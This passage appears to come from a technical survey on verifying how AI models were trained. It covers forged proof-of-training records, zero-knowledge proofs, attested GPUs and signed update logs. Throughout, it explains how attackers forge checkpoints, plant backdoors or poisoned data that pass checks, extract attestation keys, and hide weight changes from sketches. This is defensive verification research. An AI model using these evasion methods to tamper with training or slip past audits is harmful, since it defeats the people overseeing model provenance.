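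In the full procedure, the verifier uses memorization, validation loss and weight movements to choose suspicious segments, adds some random ones, and replays them all. Replay is still needed because an attacker can train on the declared data and also do something harmful. In the comparison by Su and colleagues, an attacker pushing a model towards wrong answers passed a memorization check at full strength. Choi and colleagues also warn that a trainer might hide a large change by secretly using a lower learning rate than the record states.

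The procedure also has practical limits. The verifier must see the data and the weights, and needs hardware that can reproduce the training. Calculating the seed requires a dataset that exists before training starts, which rules out reinforcement learning, though a trainer who receives data in large instalments can calculate a new seed for each one.

### Ownership checks without the training data

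An owner may not want to show private training data even to a court. One earlier scheme avoids this by examining only statistical patterns in the checkpoints. Its designers assumed that a thief would have much less data than the owner, for example no more than a tenth as much. Chang, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Understanding and Enhancing Security of Proof-of-Training for DNN Model Ownership Verification*, broke the scheme with a modified version of a known attack. They note that a thief can have all the data if the owner trained on a public dataset.

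Hiding the data makes forgery easier because the thief doesn't have to find examples that fit the checkpoints. The thief can make the checkpoints by interpolating from random weights to the stolen model. In a more elaborate attack, the thief trains the stolen model on wrong labels while pulling it towards random weights, then reverses the order of the checkpoints so that the model appears to learn.

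The thief can also forge the record by working forwards with a dishonest loss:

$$L'(w) = L(w) + \alpha\, d(w, w^*)$$

Here $w^*$ is the stolen model, and $d$ measures the distance to it. A large $\alpha$ makes training reach $w^*$ in far fewer steps than honest training. Jia and colleagues dismissed this attack because the loss code would have to contain the stolen weights. But Chang and colleagues assume that trainers submit their code as executable programs, where a verifier would struggle to find the weights.

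In one verification method, the verifier tries to recover useful training data from the checkpoints. The verifier picks a stretch of the record and adjusts synthetic examples until training on them from the stretch's first checkpoint produces weights close to its last. The verifier then trains new models on these examples and tests them on a small set of genuine data. In an honest run, the real data determined how the weights moved, so a new model should learn something about the task from the synthetic examples. Updates that simply move the weights toward $w^*$ contain much less of this information. When several people claim the same model, the verifier accepts the claim whose synthetic examples give the highest average accuracy.

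Chang and colleagues report that their method identified the real owner under the attacks that had defeated earlier schemes, and that the difference grew with larger models and more complex datasets. Their theoretical argument assumes that finding data to produce a chosen update takes more computation than calculating an update. This assumption resembles Jia and colleagues' conjecture about running training backwards, and neither has been proved. The argument also does not cover thieves who are willing to use more computation than honest training requires.

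Because the verifier works with synthetic examples, the result can't show whether the trainer used a particular book or photograph. The method also compares rival claims with each other instead of with a fixed standard, so if the real owner doesn't take part, the verifier would accept the most convincing forgery.

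## Can cryptographic proofs or secure hardware rule tampering out?

A verifier who replays a sample of segments can miss a single false step, and any tolerance for rounding lets an attacker make small changes undetected. In principle, a zero-knowledge proof of training avoids both problems. It shows the verifier that every step followed the declared procedure, without revealing the data or the weights. But making the proof typically takes the trainer at least a thousand times as much computing as the training itself. Secure hardware slows training far less, but the verifier has to trust the chip's manufacturer.

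### How a proof of training works

In *Experimenting with Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training* (Garg, Goel et al., 2023), the trainer publishes one commitment to the dataset and another to the model, then proves that running the declared algorithm on the committed dataset produces the committed model. The verifier receives the commitments, the proof and the training settings, such as the number of steps, the learning rate and the batch size. The proof must also cover the starting weights, through either a further commitment or a declared seed.

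The trainer next rewrites each training step as equations between whole numbers. Proof systems do their arithmetic in a finite field, usually the whole numbers modulo a large prime, where every result is exact. Take the first parameter of the two-parameter network and count everything in hundredths. The weight of 1.0 becomes 100, the learning rate of 0.1 becomes 10, and the gradient, which is 0.4 times the weight, is 40 times the weight before rounding. Multiplying hundredths by hundredths gives ten-thousandths, so the program has to divide by 100 and round down after each multiplication. The equations for one step are

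$$40\,w = 100\,g + r, \qquad 10\,g = 100\,m + r', \qquad w' = w - m$$

where $g$ is the gradient, $m$ is the movement, $w'$ is the new weight, and the remainders $r$ and $r'$ must lie between 0 and 99. Starting from $w = 100$, this gives $g = 40$, $m = 4$ and $w' = 96$, which stands for 0.96. A trainer who flips the sign and uses $g = -40$ needs a remainder of 8,000 in the first equation, so the proof fails. The limit on the remainders is essential, because with a large enough remainder any gradient would fit.

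A step of a real network involves billions of such equations, and the verifier can't check them one by one. Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, explain that most provers for large models use the sumcheck protocol for matrix products, since every entry of a matrix product is a long sum. Suppose the trainer has committed to the numbers 3, 1, 4 and 2 and claims that they add up to 10. The formula $f(x, y) = 3 + x - 2y$ produces all four when $x$ and $y$ are 0 or 1. The trainer adds up over $y$ but leaves $x$ open, and sends the result:

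$$f(x, 0) + f(x, 1) = 4 + 2x$$

The verifier checks that the values at $x = 0$ and $x = 1$ add up to 10, then picks a random $x$, say 5. The trainer then has to show that $f(5, 0) + f(5, 1)$ is 14. After a second round like this, only one value of $f$ is left to check, and the verifier compares it with the commitment.

A trainer who claimed a total of 11 would have to send a false formula, such as $5 + x$. Two different lines cross at most once, so a random $x$ from a very large field almost certainly leaves the trainer with another false claim to defend, and the final check exposes it. Each round halves the number of terms, so a sum of a billion terms takes about 30 rounds.

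Functions such as the exponential are awkward to write as equations, so the trainer instead proves that each input-output pair appears in a table of correct pairs.

The last stage chains the steps together. *Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks* (Abbaszadeh, Pappas et al., 2024) describes Kaizen, a system in which the trainer commits to the new weights after every step and attaches a proof. Each proof covers the latest step and the validity of the previous proof, so the final proof covers the whole run. The final proof's size and checking time don't depend on the run's length, and the trainer doesn't have to fix the number of steps in advance.

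### What a valid proof leaves open

According to *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025), a trainer who uses an unauthorized example, skips or reorders an update, or changes a setting will fail the check except with negligible probability. This guarantee holds up to the approximations built into the equations. Such a proof would expose a single false step among a million, or a checkpoint that no training step produced. If the equations include the optimizer state, the proof would also expose an edited velocity.

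Poisoned examples in the committed dataset pass verification, as they do in a replay. Keeping the dataset secret can make them harder to discover, because nobody else can inspect it. Garg and colleagues note that the trainer can use the same commitment to prove other facts about the dataset, for instance that it contains particular examples. This helps only when the verifier knows what to look for, but the victim of a backdoor doesn't know the trigger.

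To prevent Goldwasser and colleagues' backdoor, the proof must also cover the random draws, but even then a trainer who picks the seed can choose among several runs. Tan, Gascón and colleagues (2025) observe that existing protocols prove the entire training process from the data and a random seed, and they propose an alternative based on how close the model is to the optimum (*Founding Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training on Optimum Vicinity*). This would leave the seed little influence when the loss has a single minimum, but not in deep networks, whose losses have many minima.

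A flawed procedure also passes verification, such as one whose declared loss has had a minus sign slipped into it. Other people can at least read that loss and may spot the error. *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) points out that these proofs do not hide the training process, which is often a trade secret, because the public verification algorithm essentially encodes it.

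A proof of fine-tuning takes the original model as given, so if somebody planted a backdoor in that model earlier, an honest and fully proven run can leave it in place.

### From logistic regression to language models

Garg and colleagues built their proof for logistic regression. An earlier attempt with a general-purpose proof system had run out of memory on a linear model with only 2,000 training examples, partly because rounding after every multiplication requires so many equations. In Garg and colleagues' method, the trainer therefore simulates several parties who compute the model together on secret shares, which reduces the computation needed for rounding. The trainer commits to what each party would have seen, and the verifier then picks a few of the parties at random. The trainer gives a short proof that each of those parties did its arithmetic correctly, instead of handing over their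 complete records.

The test used 262,144 records with 1,024 features each. Training took about one second. Making the proof took 518 seconds, plus 3,690 seconds for data checks that the trainer can reuse for other models, and an untimed preparatory phase. The verifier needed 26.5 seconds. A verifier with access to the data could have repeated the training 26 times in that time, so the proof is worthwhile mainly when the data must stay secret.

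Kaizen handles a much larger model, an image network with 10 million parameters, but takes 15 minutes per step with 16 images in each batch. At that rate, proving one epoch on the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10 (3,125 steps) would take more than a month. *zkDL* (Sun, Bai and colleagues, 2023) reduces the time by proving different layers and steps together instead of one after another. It also uses a special proof for ReLU units and software written for GPUs. *Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) gives *zkDL*'s time as less than a second per update for 10 million parameters. This somewhat overstates the difference between the two systems, since Kaizen's 15 minutes include linking each proof to the previous one.

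For language models, researchers have so far concentrated on LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that leaves the original weights fixed and trains small matrices added to them, so the trainer can commit to the original weights once and reuse the commitment at every step. The table gives the results each system's developers reported. Xia, Xu and Wang warn against comparing such times directly, because the hardware, security levels and number formats differ.

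| System | What the trainer trains | Proving time | Proof size and checking time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Garg and colleagues | Logistic regression with 1,024 features | About 70 minutes for the run | Under 350 MB; 26.5 seconds |
| Kaizen | Image network, 10 million parameters | 15 minutes per step | 1.63 MB; 0.13 seconds for the whole run |
| *zkDL* | Network with 10 million parameters | Under 1 second per step | |
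| VeriLoRA | Added matrices in language models of 3 to 13 billion parameters | 122–249 seconds per step | |
| *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* | Added matrices in a language model of unreported size | 17–31 seconds per step | Under 0.2 seconds |

VeriLoRA takes 249 seconds to prove one training step, about a thousand times as long as the step itself, so proving a fine-tuning run of 1,000 steps would take almost three days. Xia, Xu and Wang ran the system themselves and found that checking a proof took 14% to 31% as long as making it. At that rate, the verifier spends more than a hundred times as long checking a step as the trainer spent computing it. Proofs also need a lot of memory because they have to account for every intermediate value. Proving one step for a model with 7 billion parameters uses about 2.9 terabytes of GPU memory in total, and fits on an 80-gigabyte GPU only because the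 program works through one layer at a time.

*zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) proves how well the finished model performs, not how it was trained. The trainer commits to the finished weights, an auditor then chooses some texts, and the trainer proves the committed model's loss on them. Because the trainer commits before seeing the texts, it can't adjust the model to suit them. At 512 tokens of text, the proofs take 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters and 131 seconds for 13 billion, though these times cover the main operations measured one by one, not a complete proof. The method can confirm a claim about a model's performance without revealing its weights. It gives no evidence about the updates, so a model with a hidden trigger would pass as easily as it passes an ordinary test.

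None of these systems can prove the full training of a large language model. *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, 2026) cites an estimate that proofs would multiply the cost of the largest runs by about 500,000. At that rate, a \$100 million run would cost \$50 trillion.

They also object that existing proofs cover a different calculation from the one GPUs perform. GPUs train in floating-point arithmetic, while the proofs use fixed-point numbers, like the hundredths in the example. In that example, a second step takes the weight from 0.96 to 0.93, whereas more precise arithmetic gives 0.9216. Real systems keep many more digits, but a proof of the fixed-point calculation still can't establish exactly what a GPU computed in floating point.

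Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues propose proving only sampled parts of a training run, using the GPU's own number formats. The trainer would fix the order of all operations and publish hashes of intermediate results at every step. Devices on the network cables would separately record the traffic between machines, making it harder for the trainer to publish consistent hashes for a run that never took place. When an auditor picked a step, the trainer would repeat it on GPUs and prove that randomly chosen entries in the intermediate results agree with the published hashes and the declared operations.

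For a model with 405 billion parameters, Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate a training overhead of 2% to 10%, not counting the proofs. That estimate excludes runs in which several GPUs share each layer. Existing methods for keeping the order of operations fixed in such runs reduce the communication speed between GPUs by 64% to 89%. Nobody has built the system, and they expect a working demonstration to take about 36 months. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposes examining sampled records on isolated computers for now and keeping zero-knowledge proofs as a fallback "if and when they mature".

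### Attested processors and GPUs

*GOAT*, by Asvadishirehjini and colleagues, uses a protected part of the processor called a trusted execution environment, or enclave. It uses Intel's version, SGX, which encrypts the enclave's memory and detects direct attempts to alter it.

Remote attestation lets a customer check what is running in the enclave. When the program loads, the processor computes a hash of the program's code, called a measurement. The customer sends a fresh random number, and the processor signs this number and the measurement with a key that traces back to the manufacturer. The customer checks the signature and compares the measurement with the hash of the expected program. The customer sends the key that decrypts the training data only after these checks pass. In *GOAT*, the program in the enclave signs the finished model unless it has detected a violation during training.

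SGX protects only programs on the main processor, but recent Nvidia data-centre GPUs also support attestation. The GPU measures its own firmware and settings and signs the result with a key built into the chip. The training program runs in a protected virtual machine on the main processor and exchanges encrypted data with the GPU. The verifier needs attestations from both the virtual machine and the GPU, because the GPU's measurement doesn't identify the training program.

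A correct measurement shows which code is running, but not whether its inputs are sound. If the program reads a poisoned dataset or resumes from an altered checkpoint, its measurement is the same as in an honest run. The program can hash every file it reads and include the hashes in the signed result. The verifier then knows which dataset the trainer used, but not whether it is clean. Asvadishirehjini and colleagues assume that the data come from honest users and contain no malicious examples. The measurement also matches the expected value if the declared code itself contains a malicious loss function.

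Secure hardware can fail too. Su and colleagues note that its guarantees depend on isolation, attestation and assumptions about side channels, which are signals, such as timing, that leak information from a protected program. They cite recent work in which AI programs on trusted hardware remained vulnerable to flaws in the chip's design and attacks from the host machine. While leaked training data compromises only the customer's privacy, a leaked attestation key lets an attacker sign a report for a program that never ran in an enclave.

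In 2025, several research groups attacked Intel and AMD server processors with cheap devices connected between the processor and its memory, and in some cases obtained attestation keys. Both companies responded that their protections are not designed to stop attacks that require physical access to the machine. This is a serious gap for verifying training, because a dishonest trainer may own the machines. It matters less when the trainer rents them from a cloud company that is not involved in the fraud.

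Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues point out that governments that agreed to check each other's training runs would also all have to trust the handful of companies that own the designs of these chips. They estimate that designing, certifying and installing chips made for verification would take six to ten years.

### A signed record of every update

Liu and Sharma wanted a check that works on ordinary hardware and doesn't require a proof of every step. In their system, a second program runs beside the training program and records each update as it happens:

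1. Before the update, it records a short summary of the weights, called a sketch, together with hashes of the optimizer state and the batch.
2. After the update, it records the new sketch and the new hash of the optimizer state.
3. It hashes the record so far to obtain a random number, which decides whether to check the update. In the main tests, it checked 1% of them.
4. To check an update, it restores the earlier state and runs the declared update rule again. It compares the sketch, the whole optimizer state and one randomly chosen weight with the trainer's results.
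5. It adds a hash of the previous record and signs the new one with a key that it uses only once.

Because the random number depends on the results already recorded, the trainer can't wait to see which updates will escape a check and cheat only on those. The hashes and signatures link the records in a chain, so a later change to one record breaks the links after it. A verifier can confirm from the chain, without further training, that each update started from the weights and optimizer state that the previous one produced, and that the final model matches its recorded sketch.

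The chain also contains hashes of all short stretches of the training text, so a verifier can test whether a particular passage, such as a benchmark question, was in the data. To stop the trainer from hiding data in the update rule, the system saves the rule as a compiled program with no outside inputs and measures its size.

The sketch is much smaller than the weights. The program multiplies each row $\theta$ of a weight matrix by a fixed matrix $Q$, whose columns are random directions of length 1 at right angles to one another. A change $\delta$ in the row escapes the sketch only if

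$$\delta Q = 0$$

Suppose a row has four weights and $Q$ has the single column $(0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5)$. Adding 0.1 to one weight changes the sketch by 0.05, but subtracting 0.1 from another weight as well cancels the change. Liu and Sharma prove that with $\ell$ random columns, any change that leaves the sketch the same must alter at least $\ell + 1$ weights in the row. Using more columns therefore raises the minimum number of weights a hidden change must alter, so the random check of a single weight is more likely to catch it.

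The language models tested had 100 million to 2 billion parameters. For the largest, with 2.02 billion parameters split across two GPUs, training took at most 1.19 times as long and used at most 1.11 times as much memory. The system works best when training is split across GPUs, because it can copy data while they communicate.

In the attack tests, Liu and Sharma replaced, added or removed training text. The system detected these changes almost every time at the amounts earlier research had found sufficient for poisoning. It also caught undeclared additions, which memorization tests often miss. However, the altered text was spread evenly over the run. If an attacker confined it to ten updates, checking 1% of updates would catch at least one of them only 10% of the time. About 300 updates would have to be false for the same check to have a 95% chance of catching one.

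Liu and Sharma also tried to defeat the sketch on a finished model with 100 million parameters. They adjusted the model's weights to change its answers on chosen texts, while keeping the sketch and the model's behaviour on training texts as close as possible to the original. The sketch detected every attempt they report. Requiring the changes to stay hidden also made it harder to alter the chosen answers without damaging the rest.

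### The theorem and the obfuscated program

The proven guarantee is far weaker than these results. Leaving out negligible terms, Liu and Sharma's theorem bounds the chance that a record with $k$ false updates passes by

$$\Pr[\text{pass}] \le \left(1 - p\,\frac{\ell+1}{N}\right)^k$$

where $p$ is the share of updates checked, $N$ is the number of parameters and $\ell$ is the smallest number of sketch columns for any matrix. Suppose each row has 2,000 weights and the sketch has 20 columns. With 2.02 billion parameters and 1% of updates checked, the guaranteed chance of catching one false update is about one in ten billion.

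In this worst case, the attacker changes just 21 weights in one row and hides the change perfectly. Such a small edit might do little harm, but hiding a change to 21 weights in every row would alter about 1% of the model, and the guaranteed chance of detection would still be only about one in 10,000 per update. For changes that do affect the sketch or the optimizer state, the guaranteed chance of detection is 1% per update. The test on the finished model suggests that useful hidden changes are hard for an attacker to find, but it covered only one small model and no attacks during training.

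The theorem also assumes that the trainer can't forge the part of the system that signs the records. Liu and Sharma propose securing this part with a zero-knowledge virtual machine, which runs a program and proves that it ran correctly. The signing program needs little computation compared with training, so proving that it ran correctly is much more realistic than proving that every gradient was computed correctly.

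Their working system uses a faster method, an obfuscated program that runs on the trainer's own machine and is scrambled to hide its code and secret keys. Liu and Sharma say openly that they are making an engineering assumption that the trainer can't imitate this program, copy its code or modify it unnoticed. The theorem doesn't prove that assumption. In their threat model, the trainer controls the training script, memory and storage, and so has ample opportunity to study the program. The trainer's code also shares a Python interpreter with some of the checking functions, and Liu and Sharma call their protection against interference there "best-effort".

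Anyone who recovered the signing keys could write a complete, validly signed chain for a fabricated run, including the results of checks that never happened. The running time of 1.19 is for the version with the obfuscated program, so it does not show how long a run with the security described by the theorem would take. Moving the signing program into an attested processor would replace the assumption about obfuscation with trust in the manufacturer and in whoever has physical access to the machine.
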